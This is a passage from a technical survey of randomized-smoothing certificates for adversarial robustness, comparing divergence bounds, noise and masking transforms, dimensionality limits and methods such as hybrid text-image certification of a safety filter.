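Li and colleagues' Rényi threshold also reduces to this as the order β approaches 1. Under Gaussian noise the divergence is r²/(2σ²), so probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 give a radius of 1.01σ. The exact radius is 1.28σ. The f-divergence radius is smaller because its certificate covers every distribution within the divergence limit, most of which are not Gaussian noise around any image.

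The approach is more useful in CRFL than the Gaussian example suggests. CRFL covers *federated learning*, where many participants train a shared model and some may try to plant a hidden flaw. It adds noise to the model's weights, so certification requires comparing the distributions of weights with and without the attack after many rounds of training. Nobody can write down the likelihood ratio of these distributions, but their divergence can be bounded round by round. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) applies the same kind of dual to a classifier with noise in both its weights and its input. CRFL's general formula for the total variation distance between two Gaussians needs correcting before use, because it has σ in the denominator instead of 2σ, although a later proof in the same paper uses the right version.

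### Comparing the rules

The following table gives the certified ℓ2 radius under Gaussian noise, in multiples of σ, for two labels with the stated probabilities. Each entry uses the best available value of ε or β.

| Rule | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.999 / 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDP, original noise formula | 0.06 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| PixelDP, exact noise formula | 0.25 | 1.05 | 1.32 | 1.42 |
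| Total variation | 0.25 | 1.05 | 1.32 | 1.35 |
| Kullback-Leibler | 0.20 | 1.01 | 1.80 | 2.35 |
| Rényi, best order | 0.20 | 1.03 | 1.91 | 2.58 |
| Exact | 0.25 | 1.28 | 2.33 | 3.09 |

Total variation certifies a larger radius than the Rényi rule until p_A reaches about 0.91, then quickly falls behind, because the divergences differ in how much they must grow before two labels can tie. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, a tie requires a total variation shift of 0.49. With 0.999 and 0.001, it requires 0.499, so making the runner-up ten times rarer adds almost nothing to the total variation radius. The Kullback-Leibler divergence needed for a tie rises from 1.61 to 2.76 over the same change, and keeps rising without limit as the runner-up becomes rarer. Rényi divergences behave the same way because they depend on the ratio by which a probability grows, which is fifty when an attacker raises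 a label from 0.01 to 0.50.

Ratios matter less when the labels are nearly tied. If the margin m is small, the total variation radius is about 1.25mσ, almost the same as the exact radius, while the Rényi radius is only about mσ. Throughout the table, the Rényi radius is 17% to 20% below the exact one. The Rényi rule reduces the whole likelihood ratio to one average, so its radius must also hold for distributions that have the same average as a shifted Gaussian but would change the class probabilities more.

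Replacing PixelDP's noise formula with Balle and Wang's exact one nearly triples the radius when the leader's probability is 0.90, but the radius is still no larger than the one from total variation until the leader is almost certain. PixelDP's condition allows the leader's probability to shrink by a factor of e^ε. For a label with probability 0.99, limiting how far the remaining 0.01 can grow gives a much tighter bound. At r = 1.32σ, where the total variation bound has already fallen to 0.50, the leader's probability is still at least 0.84.

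All six rules use the same probabilities, so the exact formula requires no extra passes through the network. Cohen and colleagues applied their formula and the two earlier ones to ImageNet at σ = 0.25, and theirs gave the highest certified accuracy.

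## Choosing a randomized transform for the expected attack

Gaussian noise certifies an ℓ2 ball, but many attacks are limited in other ways. An attacker may change pixel brightness by up to a fixed total, alter a few pixels or words arbitrarily, or rotate the whole image. Ordering outcomes by likelihood ratio works for all of these attacks, but each needs a transform that makes the randomized copies of the original and altered inputs overlap as much as possible. Gaussian noise is still the usual choice for ℓ∞ limits, although the certified radius shrinks as the number of pixels grows.

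### Laplace and uniform noise for ℓ1 attacks

Suppose the transform adds to each colour value an independent number drawn uniformly between −λ and λ. The noisy copies of an image then fill a cube of half-width λ, and a perturbation δ slides the cube. If the ℓ1 norm r of δ is at most 2λ, the old and new cubes share a fraction

∏ (1 − |δ_i|/(2λ)) ≥ 1 − r/(2λ)

of their volume. The two sides are equal when the attacker spends the whole budget on one colour value.

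Noisy images in the shared region are equally likely around both inputs, and all others can occur around only one of them. The worst base classifier returns the leading label throughout the region that the attack removes, so the label loses probability r/(2λ), which is the total variation distance. Subtracting that distance was wasteful under Gaussian noise, but here it gives the exact worst case. The leader keeps its majority as long as p_A − r/(2λ) exceeds 1/2, so

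R = 2λ(p_A − 1/2).

This radius cannot exceed λ, even when p_A is 1. Laplace noise has no such ceiling. Yang and colleagues compare the two at equal standard deviation σ, which makes the half-width of the cube √3σ and the Laplace scale σ/√2. The ℓ1 radii are then:

| p_A | Laplace | Gaussian | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.16σ | 0.25σ | 0.35σ |
| 0.75 | 0.49σ | 0.67σ | 0.87σ |
| 0.90 | 1.14σ | 1.28σ | 1.39σ |
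| 0.99 | 2.77σ | 2.33σ | 1.70σ |

Uniform noise over a cube gives the largest radius until p_A reaches about 0.93, and Laplace noise does above about 0.95. Geometry explains the cube's advantage near p_A = 1/2. When a body moves a short distance, the volume it newly covers is that distance times the area of its shadow in the direction of movement. Yang and colleagues prove that among bodies of equal volume, the cube minimizes the largest such volume for ℓ1 perturbations, and the ball does so for ℓ2. Their theorem about noise distributions applies to inputs that the smoothed classifier only just gets right, so it does not rank distributions at high p_A.

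In their experiments uniform noise gave higher certified accuracy at every ℓ1 radius they tested:

| Dataset and noise | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Laplace | 48% | 40% | 26% | 14% |
| ImageNet, uniform | 55% | 49% | 42% | 25% |
| CIFAR-10, Laplace | 61% | 39% | 16% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 70% | 59% | 43% | 18% |

A perturbation with an ℓ1 norm of 4.0 can change four colour values from black to white. The formula accounts for only part of the difference. At a given σ, simple fully connected networks reached the same clean accuracy under all three kinds of noise, but the large convolutional networks that produced these figures learned much better under uniform noise.

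### Averaging over every possible draw

Estimating p_A from samples reduces the certified radius and leaves a small chance that the certificate is wrong. *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) removes both drawbacks by replacing the noise with random thresholds.

Let λ be at least 1/2. For each colour value x_i, between 0 and 1, the transform draws a threshold s_i uniformly between 0 and 2λ. A threshold below 1 splits the range from 0 to 1 in two, and the network receives the midpoint of the part that contains x_i. If the threshold is 1 or more, the network receives 1/2, which carries no information about x_i. If an attacker changes x_i by δ_i, the value the network receives at position i changes only if the threshold falls between the old and new values of x_i, which has probability |δ_i|/(2λ). The probability of a change anywhere in the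 image is at most the sum of these probabilities, r/(2λ), where r is the sum of the |δ_i|. This is the same bound as for uniform noise.

The sum is a valid bound no matter how the thresholds depend on one another, so a single random number s can set all of them. Levine and Feizi fix the offsets v_i when they train the network, and use s + v_i as the threshold for position i, wrapping around at 2λ. Stored images have only 255 brightness steps, so s needs to take only 2λ · 255 values. The program runs the network once for each value and averages the results to get the exact output distribution. The certificate therefore holds with certainty for every altered image that uses the same brightness steps.

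Exact probabilities also make it easy to use the runner-up, and the radius becomes λ(p_A − p_B).

The offsets matter at high noise levels. If all thresholds were equal, every pixel would turn grey whenever s reached 1. At σ = 3.5, where λ is about 6.06, that would happen in 92% of draws.

This shortcut does not work with ordinary uniform noise. Levine and Feizi give an example with two pixels, λ = 1/2 and the same noise added to both. The base classifier checks whether the first pixel exceeds the second by more than 0.4. The shared noise does not affect that difference, so moving the image from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.4), an ℓ1 distance of 0.4, changes the label's probability from 1 to 0. With independent noise, the probability could have changed by at most 0.4.

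At σ = 3.5 the method needs 3,091 passes through the network per image, compared with the 100,000 samples Yang and colleagues used. On CIFAR-10 the time fell from 13.44 to 0.41 seconds per image. Certified accuracy rose from 27% to 36% at ℓ1 radius 4.0, but only from 71% to 72% at radius 0.5. At moderate noise levels, most of the improvement came from removing the sampling error. At high levels the representation mattered more, because the network had to learn to ignore only the value 1/2 instead of a wide range of meaningless values.

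### Masking pixels and words

An attacker who can replace a pixel or word with any other can make a change too large for additive noise to mask. Randomly hiding most of the input works better, because an altered pixel or word has no effect on the copies in which it is hidden.

Suppose the input has n positions, the transform keeps k of them at random and masks the rest, and the attacker alters d positions. There are C(n, k) equally likely choices of what to keep, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Of these, C(n − d, k) avoid every altered position and produce identical copies of the original and altered inputs. The copies therefore differ with probability

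Δ = 1 − C(n − d, k)/C(n, k).

No label's probability can change by more than Δ, so the top label keeps its majority if p_A − Δ > 1/2. With n = 100 positions, k = 10 of them visible and d = 2 altered, both altered positions stay hidden with probability (90 · 89)/(100 · 99) ≈ 0.81. Δ is therefore about 0.19, and p_A must exceed about 0.69. If the runner-up's probability p_B is also known, a margin p_A − p_B above 2Δ, or about 0.38, is enough. The certified distance is the number of altered positions, regardless of how much each one changes.

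As with uniform noise, a masked copy is either equally likely to come from both inputs or can come from only one, so Δ is the exact worst case. With 10 of 100 positions visible, Δ first exceeds 1/2 at seven altered positions, so no classifier can be certified for more than six. Keeping fewer positions visible raises this limit but makes the base classifier's task harder.

In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) kept 45 of the 784 pixels in each handwritten digit. The smoothed classifier classified about 97% of test images correctly and certified more than half of the test images against any change to 8 pixels. At that distance Δ is 0.38, so the network had to label at least 88% of the masked copies correctly. With only 5 visible pixels, accuracy fell to about 32%. On ImageNet the median certificate was 16 pixels, while a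 concurrent method that replaced pixels with random values had a median of 1.

The network must be able to distinguish a masked pixel from a black one. Levine and Feizi encode a grey value s as the pair (s, 1 − s) and a masked pixel as (0, 0), which no grey value produces.

If the altered pixels form a single patch, such as a sticker, random masking is unnecessary. A program can instead classify a fixed set of partial views of the image and count the votes exactly. The views are arranged so that a patch can overlap only a limited share of them.

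### Brightness, blur and rotation

Adding 0.1 to every value of a 224 by 224 colour image only brightens it, but the change has an ℓ2 norm of about 39, which is beyond any practical ℓ2 certificate. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) instead measures such changes by their parameter, here the number b that the attacker adds to every value. In the paper's tests, random brightness changes within ±40% cut an ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8%.

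The transform for this attack adds a random amount of brightness, drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, to the whole image. If the attacker has already added b, the total change is b plus the noise. Certification then requires comparing two one-dimensional Gaussians whose centres are b apart, so the Gaussian radius formula gives the certified range of b.

The argument relies on two brightness changes in a row having the same effect as one larger change. Li, Rimanic and colleagues call a transformation *resolvable* if applying it twice always gives the same result as applying it once with some other parameter. Clipping pixel values at black and white after the attacker's change would break this property.

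Gaussian blur is also resolvable, and the squared widths of successive blurs add. A blur cannot be negative, so one-sided noise is enough. With exponential noise of mean λ, ordering the outcomes by likelihood ratio gives a certified radius of R = −λ log(2(1 − p_A)). Laplace noise gives the same expression, but at equal standard deviation the radius with exponential noise is 41% larger because the noise only has to cover changes in one direction.

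Rotation is not resolvable, because rotating an image twice by 15° gives a slightly different result from rotating it once by 30°. The pixels of a rotated image rarely land on the grid, so software interpolates between neighbouring pixels each time. Random rotations of the original and of the attacked image produce two sets of images that look alike but may have no members in common, so their overlap cannot be calculated from the angles.

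Li, Rimanic and colleagues therefore return to Gaussian pixel noise. They rotate the image to many angles within the range to be certified and compute a certified ℓ2 radius for each rotated image. If all the rotated images receive the same label, and every other rotation in the range lies within the certified radius of one of them, the label holds for the whole range.

The largest distance from an image in the range to its nearest sampled neighbour is the *interpolation error*. Proving that it is small enough requires a proven limit on how fast the image changes with the angle, because however many angles are checked, the attacker can choose one between them. For example, if one degree of rotation moves an image by at most 20 in ℓ2 norm and every certified radius is 0.5, the angles must be less than 0.05° apart. Certifying ±30° then takes more than 1,200 rotated images, each with its own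 estimate of the class probabilities. Li, Rimanic and colleagues reduced the computation by using tighter limits and sampling progressively, and certified 30.4% of ImageNet test images against rotations within ±30°.

The certified distance is an angle of rotation, and it applies only to one way of rotating a digital image. A photograph taken with a tilted camera differs from a software rotation in perspective, lighting and sensor noise, so the certificate does not cover it.

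### Text and images together

Some inputs have both discrete and continuous parts. For example, a safety filter may have to judge an image and a caption that are harmless separately but hateful together. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu et al., 2026) adds independent noise to each part and certifies against an attacker who changes both.

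Separate certificates for the text and the image do not guarantee robustness when both are attacked at once. Suppose p_A is 0.90, the text attack can shift probabilities by 0.30 under masking, and the image attack has length σ. The label's probability stays at or above 0.60 under the text attack alone and 0.61 under the image attack alone, so both certificates hold. Together, the attacks can reduce it to 0.37.

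To find the joint worst case, one multiplies the two likelihood ratios and orders the combined outcomes by the product. For a noisy text z, let γ(z) be its probability around the altered text divided by its probability around the original. Every text z then has its own half-space of images, which ends at

a(z) = r/(2σ) + (σ/r) · (log t − log γ(z))

standard deviations from the original image. The threshold t is the same for all texts. A program adjusts it until the average of Φ(a(z)) over noisy copies of the original text equals p_A. The lowest possible probability after the attack is then the average of Φ(a(z) − r/σ) over noisy copies of the altered text. With text alone, outcomes often tie and the last one has to be split. Gaussian noise on the image removes the ties, so there is always exactly one suitable t.

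Delattre and colleagues tested the method on LLaVAGuard, a model that checks images and text against a safety policy. They built 400 examples from a collection of hateful memes, each pairing an image and text that were safe alone but unsafe together. The attacker could append tokens (words or word fragments) to the text and perturb the image in ℓ2. The text transform replaced each appended token with a random one with probability 0.25. Masking at the same rate would have masked both tokens of a two-token suffix in only one copy in 16.

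On the 100 examples that at least one method could certify, the average results were:

| Method | Image radius | Appended tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image noise only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text noise only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Both | 3.76 | 3.07 |

The image radius in the last row also allows for one appended token. For three appended tokens and an image radius of 0.5, the filter's certified accuracy was 38% at σ = 0.5. Certifying each input took about 500 seconds on an H100 processor, compared with 156 seconds for the image alone.

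These radii are not comparable with those of a majority vote. Delattre and colleagues certify that an unsafe input stays flagged, and their filter flags an input when the probability of "unsafe" exceeds 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. An input that looks unsafe in only half of its noisy copies therefore has an image radius of 3.91σ, whereas a majority vote would give it a radius of zero. The low threshold also causes false alarms, because the filter flags a harmless input if more than about one in 22,000 of its noisy copies looks unsafe.

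When the attacker could replace tokens anywhere in the text, the average certificate fell to 0.33 tokens for the joint method and 1.02 for text noise alone. Changing one or two words is often enough to make an unsafe prompt safe, so a large certificate would sometimes guarantee the same label for two prompts that should be labeled differently.

The method also works on tables that mix numerical and categorical columns. For a linear classifier on census records, certified accuracy was above 30% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.9 in the numerical columns when the attacker could not change the categorical ones. When the attacker could change two categorical fields, no predictions were certified beyond a radius of 0.75.

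### Replaced words in mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts language model contains many sub-networks, or experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Changing one word can change the route. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertMoE*, argue that this invalidates existing masking certificates, and propose one in two stages:

1. They mask the text many times and count how often each expert is among the most used in its layer. They then certify that after an attack the most used experts will still belong to a larger pool, typically 20% to 60% of the experts.
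2. They restrict the router to these pools and certify the label of the restricted model.

Both stages use the masking rule with an extra factor. In the second stage, the margin must exceed 2γΔ, where γ is the probability that the model returns a given label when at least one altered word is visible. Each layer and the final label can tolerate up to a certain number of replaced words, and the certified distance is the smallest of these limits.

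On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, Wang and colleagues certified 100 sentences and then attacked them within the certified distance. The table compares RanMASK, an earlier masking method, with and without the routing stage:

| Model | RanMASK: certified / broken | With CertMoE: certified / broken |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 94% / 33% | 64% / 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 89% / 39% | 44% / 9% |
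| Phi-3.5-MoE | 94% / 36% | 38% / 0% |

"Broken" is the share of certified sentences for which an attack changed the label. Other attacks might have broken more.

The low masking rate is a more likely cause of these failures than routing. The experiments masked only 20% of the words, so a single altered word stays visible in about 80% of the copies. Δ is therefore about 0.8, and no input can satisfy the certification rule p_A − Δ > 1/2. The masking bound treats the base classifier as a black box, so it also holds for a model with a router.

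The factor γ does not solve this. The leading label's probability, p_A, is at most 0.2 + 0.8γ, so 2γΔ is at least 2p_A − 0.4. With two labels the margin is 2p_A − 1, which is always smaller, so no sentence could have passed with the true γ. The sampled estimates of γ must therefore have been too low.

Enlarging the pool from 20% to 40% of the experts in Qwen1.5-MoE raised the share of broken certificates from 6% to 45%. A valid certificate would stay within its stated failure rate of 10% at any pool size. CertMoE seems to select sentences that are harder to attack, which can be useful, but it does not prove that their labels are stable. A sound certificate for the same models would need to mask more than half of the words and would lose some accuracy.

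Even a sound certificate of this kind would cover only words replaced in place. Adding "frankly" to the front of "the film was not good" moves every later word by one position, so this single insertion counts as a change to the whole sentence. A paraphrase such as "I did not enjoy it" keeps the meaning but hardly any of the positions. Replacing "good" with "bad" changes only one word, so a certificate for one replacement would require the label to stay the same. The number of replaced words has no fixed relation to how much the meaning changes. Wang and colleagues also caution that their results do not extend to arbitrary attacks on text.

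### Matching the transform to the attack

In the table, Δ is the masking shift 1 − C(n − d, k)/C(n, k).

| Attack | Transform | Certificate | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 perturbation | Gaussian noise | R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)) | many passes per input |
| ℓ1 perturbation | Laplace noise of scale λ | R = −λ log(2(1 − p_A)) | small radius unless p_A is near 1 |
| ℓ1 perturbation | uniform noise on a cube of half-width λ | R = 2λ(p_A − 1/2) | radius never above λ |
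| ℓ1 perturbation of a stored image | random thresholds, all cases computed | R = λ(p_A − p_B) | 2λ · 255 passes |
| d of n pixels or words replaced | keep k positions, mask the rest | p_A > 1/2 + Δ | most of the input is hidden |
| brightness change b | random brightness | Gaussian formula, applied to b | changes must combine exactly |
| rotation | Gaussian noise on many rotated copies | interpolation error below every R | one certificate per sampled angle |
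| tokens and image changed together | random tokens and Gaussian noise | joint worst-case probability above the threshold | about three times the image-only computation |

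## Limits on the certifiable radius and ways to raise them

An attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of t may change every colour value in an image by t. If the image has d values, that perturbation has an ℓ2 length of t√d, so an ℓ2 certificate with radius R covers ℓ∞ perturbations only up to R/√d. On CIFAR-10, where d is 3,072, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 converts to an ℓ∞ radius of about 2.3 brightness steps out of 255. On a 224 by 224 colour image, an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 converts to about 0.7 of a step. Colour values in stored images change in whole steps, so this converted certificate covers no stored image except the original. The ℓ2 certificate still covers many images in which fewer pixels change.

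Before training, one can compute the ℓ2 radius that an ℓ∞ limit requires. The table also gives the smallest σ that could certify that radius with 100,000 noisy copies per image and 99.9% confidence. These settings cap the radius at about 3.8σ, even if the network labels every copy correctly.

| ℓ∞ limit in steps | CIFAR-10: ℓ2 radius | CIFAR-10: smallest σ | 224 by 224: ℓ2 radius | 224 by 224: smallest σ |
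|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 1.52 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 3.04 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.23 | 6.09 | 1.60 |
| 8 | 1.74 | 0.46 | 12.17 | 3.20 |

Cohen and colleagues' best ImageNet classifier for radius 3.0, just short of two steps, used noise of σ = 1.0. It had a certified accuracy of 12% at that radius and a clean accuracy of 44%. Certifying the usual limit of eight steps would need more than three times as much noise.

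The same conversion works for any ℓp norm, which is the p-th root of the sum of |δ_i|^p. For p above 2, an ℓ2 radius R covers perturbations of ℓp norm up to R/d^(1/2 − 1/p).

### Other noise hardly helps

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions would suit other norms as naturally as Gaussian noise suits ℓ2. They were right about ℓ1, but three papers from 2020 found severe limits for ℓp norms with p above 2.

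In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) consider noise drawn independently for each colour value from the same symmetric distribution with standard deviation σ. Their proof uses a base classifier that depends only on the sum of the values. It returns the leading label when the noise sums to at most s₁ and the runner-up when it sums to at least s₂, with both thresholds chosen to match p_A and p_B.

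If the attacker adds t to every value, the total moves by td. By symmetry, the two labels tie when it has moved by (s₁ + s₂)/2, so the attacker needs t = (s₁ + s₂)/(2d). Independent noise partly cancels, and the standard deviation of its total is only σ√d. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity falls far from its mean, therefore keeps s₁ and s₂ within a constant multiple of σ√d. The attacker's changes all add up while the noise mostly cancels, so t shrinks in proportion to σ/√d. The ℓp norm of this attack is t·d^(1/p), which gives, for p_A of at least 1/2,

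R_p ≤ σ/(2√2 · d^(1/2 − 1/p)) · (1/√(1 − p_A) + 1/√p_B).

With probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10, the bound on the ℓ∞ radius is 2.24σ/√d, while Gaussian noise already certifies 1.28σ/√d, so no other noise of this kind can improve on it by more than a factor of 1.75. For a fixed type of noise, even this possible improvement disappears as d grows, because the sum of many independent terms is nearly Gaussian and the thresholds are therefore almost the same as for Gaussian noise.

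Uniform noise, the best choice for many ℓ1 certificates, certifies much smaller ℓ∞ radii than Gaussian noise. Kumar and colleagues show that when the noise is uniform on a cube of half-width λ in d dimensions, the certified ℓ∞ radius is below 2λ/d, whatever the class probabilities. At σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, that is less than 0.15 of a brightness step. Gaussian noise at the same σ certifies a radius of 2.9 steps when p_A is 0.90.

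A different noise distribution could still help if networks classified more accurately under it. Kumar and colleagues retrained CIFAR-10 networks for several distributions and found that, at a fixed σ, the shape of the noise had almost no effect on p_A for the median image. Yang and colleagues saw networks learn better under uniform noise, but that does not help here because no increase in p_A can raise the limit of 2λ/d.

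Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, drop the assumption of independence. They ask what noise would keep the vote stable for every base classifier whenever the margin exceeds some value m. For an ℓp limit of t with p above 2, the variance of the noise on at least 99% of the colour values must be no less than a constant times

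t² · d^(1 − 2/p) · (1 − m)/m².

For ℓ∞, the noise variance has to grow in proportion to d because an attacker can move the image to a corner of a cube, at an ℓ2 distance of t√d. At least d/2 of these moves are at right angles to one another, and the noise has to be wide in all of those directions.

The bound's growth rate is more informative than its constant, which Blum and colleagues did not try to optimize. For a radius of eight brightness steps on a 224 by 224 image and a margin of 0.5, their bound gives a minimum root-mean-square noise of about 0.6, whereas Gaussian noise needs σ = 18. They conclude that Gaussian smoothing, with its ℓ2 radius divided by √d, is already almost the best smoothing method for ℓ∞.

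Yang and colleagues object that large noise is only indirect evidence of low accuracy. Their theorem concerns certified accuracy itself and covers any noise, even noise that varies arbitrarily with the input. It shows that a certificate using only label probabilities cannot keep a nontrivial accuracy at ℓp radii that shrink more slowly than d^(1/p − 1/2). Choosing a separate σ for each image, as *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) does, therefore does not avoid this limit.

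For ℓ2 itself, the certifiable radius need not shrink as the input dimension d grows. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) suggests otherwise, citing an upper bound by Wu and colleagues. The bound is 5/√d times the radius of a ball that contains a share of the noise just above p_A. It falls with d if the length of the noise stays fixed, but Gaussian noise has a length of about σ√d, which cancels the 1/√d and leaves a limit of about 5σ at any resolution.

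### More pixels of the same picture

A fixed ℓ2 radius seems less impressive on a large image than on a small one, but Cohen and colleagues argue that a high-resolution image can tolerate more noise per pixel before its content disappears.

Averaging each 4 by 4 block of pixels in a 224 by 224 image gives a 56 by 56 image. Averaging 16 independent noise values divides their standard deviation by 4, so noise of σ = 2.0 on the large image becomes σ = 0.5 on the small one. A network that can classify the small image at σ = 0.5 can therefore classify the large one at σ = 2.0 with the same p_A, and the certified ℓ2 radius for the large image is four times as large. The ℓ∞ radius stays the same because √d is also four times as large.

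This counters the claim that smoothing must get worse merely because an image has more pixels. The bound of Kumar and colleagues still holds, because it is proportional to σ and the argument lets σ grow with √d. But the argument weakens the conclusion of Blum and colleagues that the required noise will eventually hide the image, because averaging can remove noise whose variance is proportional to d, provided that the small picture still shows the image's class. For the same reason, the theorem of Yang and colleagues cannot hold for every collection of images, and it probably matters most where classes differ in fine detail.

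Kumar and colleagues tested the argument on CIFAR-10 images at 8 by 8, 16 by 16 and 32 by 32 pixels. With σ = 0.12, accuracy on noisy images rose so much with resolution that the certified radius grew even for p above 2. The argument failed when they compared CIFAR-10 with ImageNet at σ = 0.25. ImageNet images have 49 times as many values, but the median ℓ2 radius was not substantially larger, so the ℓ∞ radius was close to one seventh of that on CIFAR-10. ImageNet also has a thousand classes instead of ten, so resolution is not the only difference. Still, people usually collect high-resolution images because the task requires the detail. A quick check before training is to shrink the images and measure how much accuracy an ordinary network loses.

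*Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reduces the dimension directly, by smoothing in a low-dimensional space that leaves out directions in which the data hardly vary. Perturbations along those directions then have no effect, however large they are. This helps less against ℓ∞ attacks. Brightening every pixel by t gives a perturbation of the full ℓ2 length t√d, and a projection fitted to photographs would normally keep that direction because photographs vary widely in overall brightness.

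### What the two probabilities leave out

Some of these limits reflect real weaknesses in the smoothed classifier. If the base network only adds up colour values, the small ℓ∞ attack in Kumar and colleagues' proof changes the smoothed prediction, so no valid certificate can cover that attack. But a certificate computed only from p_A and p_B must hold for every network with those probabilities, including this one, so it can't certify a larger radius even when the network is more robust.

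In *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022) measure how much this missing information lowers the guarantee. They compare the usual certificate with a *perfect* one, which is the label's true lowest probability within the permitted distance. In their example, the noise is uniform over a ball and the network is wrong only inside a cone whose tip is at x. If the cone is extremely narrow, the label's true probability stays near 1 wherever the attacker moves. But the usual certificate must hold even for a network that is wrong everywhere outside the original ball. With 3,072 dimensions, moving x by a tenth of the ball's radius leaves an overlap of only 0.6% between the old ball and the new one, so the certificate guarantees a probability of just 0.006.

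They also looked for such slack in real networks. If the usual certificate has no slack at an image, enlarging the ball of noise must lower the label's probability. For nearly half of the correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, the probability rose when they increased the ball's radius by 0.05. The test does not measure how much larger the certificate could be, and some of the increases may be due to sampling error, since the two probabilities are probably close.

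Because the exact Gaussian radius is tight, certifying a larger one requires more information about the network. Tighter statistical estimates, such as those in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025), can bring a certificate closer to the radius for the true p_A but cannot by themselves push it past that radius.

### Measuring the slope

Mohapatra and colleagues also use the gradient of the smoothed probability, which measures how quickly the leading label's probability falls as the image moves. When only p_A is known, the worst-case classifier returns the leading label on a half-space, which gives the steepest possible slope. If the measured slope is gentler, the half-space is ruled out, and the worst-case classifier instead returns the leading label in a slab between two parallel boundaries.

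Let the slab run from w₂ to w₁, in multiples of σ from x along the direction of steepest descent, and let φ be the standard normal density. The two measurements fix the slab:

Φ(w₁) − Φ(w₂) = p_A and φ(w₁) − φ(w₂) = σ · slope.

The certified radius is σu, where u solves Φ(w₁ − u) − Φ(w₂ − u) = 1/2. (The paper's corollary reverses the sign of the difference in densities.) If the slope were known exactly, the ℓ2 radii would be:

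| p_A | p_A alone | slope at half its maximum | slope zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.25σ | 0.39σ | 0.68σ |
| 0.90 | 1.28σ | 1.43σ | 1.64σ |
| 0.99 | 2.33σ | 2.43σ | 2.58σ |

The relative gain is large only for images that the network barely gets right. In experiments with Cohen and colleagues' networks, ℓ2 certified accuracy improved only marginally. The improvements were larger for ℓ1 attacks and for attacks on the red channel alone, because the certified region now extends further in some directions than in others. Uniform noise still gave better ℓ1 certificates, though it performs poorly against ℓ2 attacks.

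Estimating the whole gradient would take about ten billion noisy copies per image on CIFAR-10 and nearly a trillion on ImageNet. The ℓ2 certificate needs only the gradient's length, which Mohapatra and colleagues estimate from the dot product of two independent, very noisy gradient estimates. They used 200,000 copies per CIFAR-10 image and 1.25 million per ImageNet image, while Cohen and colleagues used 100,000. At the speed of the 2019 experiments, 1.25 million copies would take about 23 minutes per image. An ℓ∞ certificate also needs the sum of the gradient's absolute values, and the number of copies required to estimate that sum still grows in proportion to d. Four million copies per image gave only a small ℓ∞ gain on CIFAR-10.

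Certificates could in principle also use second and higher derivatives of the smoothed probability. Under Gaussian noise, the full set of derivatives at x determines this probability everywhere, so the impossibility results of 2020 do not limit such certificates. The obstacle is the number of samples needed to estimate the derivatives.

### Sampling from a second distribution

The label's probability under another noise distribution is easier to estimate than a gradient. In the earlier example, the transform can produce only three images, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 around x and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 around x′. If p_A is 0.90, the probability of "stop sign" around x′ could fall to 0.80. If we also draw the three images with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, and the network returns "stop sign" 98% of the time, we can rule out the previous worst case. That classifier labelled the third image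 "stop sign" only half the time, so it would have returned the label 60% of the time. The only classifier that fits both measurements returns "stop sign" 80% of the time for the first image and always for the other two. The label's probability around x′ is then 0.94.

In *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) apply this idea to images. Gaussian noise in high dimensions nearly always has a length close to σ√d, so they smooth with a variant that has the same average squared length but puts more of its probability near the centre. In the theoretical analysis, the second distribution is the same noise restricted to a smaller ball.

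Li, Zhang and colleagues prove that if a network makes no errors within a ball containing a fixed share of ordinary Gaussian noise, its certified ℓ2 radius is at least 0.02σ√d when the input dimension d is large enough. On a 224 by 224 image this is 7.8σ, twice what 100,000 noisy copies can certify under the usual rule. The corresponding ℓ∞ radius is 0.02σ regardless of the number of pixels, or about 2.5 brightness steps at σ = 0.5.

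A finite sample cannot establish that the network makes no errors. If all of 100,000 copies from the smaller ball are labeled correctly, the true share of correct labels is known only to be at least 99.993%, with 99.9% confidence. In simulations, this small uncertainty quickly suppressed the growth of the certified radius with √d. The method still certified larger radii than the usual rule on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with 100,000 copies, and its advantage kept growing with 200,000 to 800,000 copies. Sampling accounts for most of the added computing time, because the extra optimization takes about the same time regardless of network size.

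### Many noise distributions

Ettedgui and colleagues prove that testing the base classifier under enough noise distributions can bring the certificate as close as desired to the perfect one. They cover the space around x with a grid of small cubes and measure the label's probability under uniform noise in each. If that probability is 1, the cube lies inside the label's region, except for a set of zero volume. Finer grids trace the region's boundary more closely. The extra noise is only for examining the base classifier. The smoothed classifier keeps its original noise, so its clean accuracy does not change.

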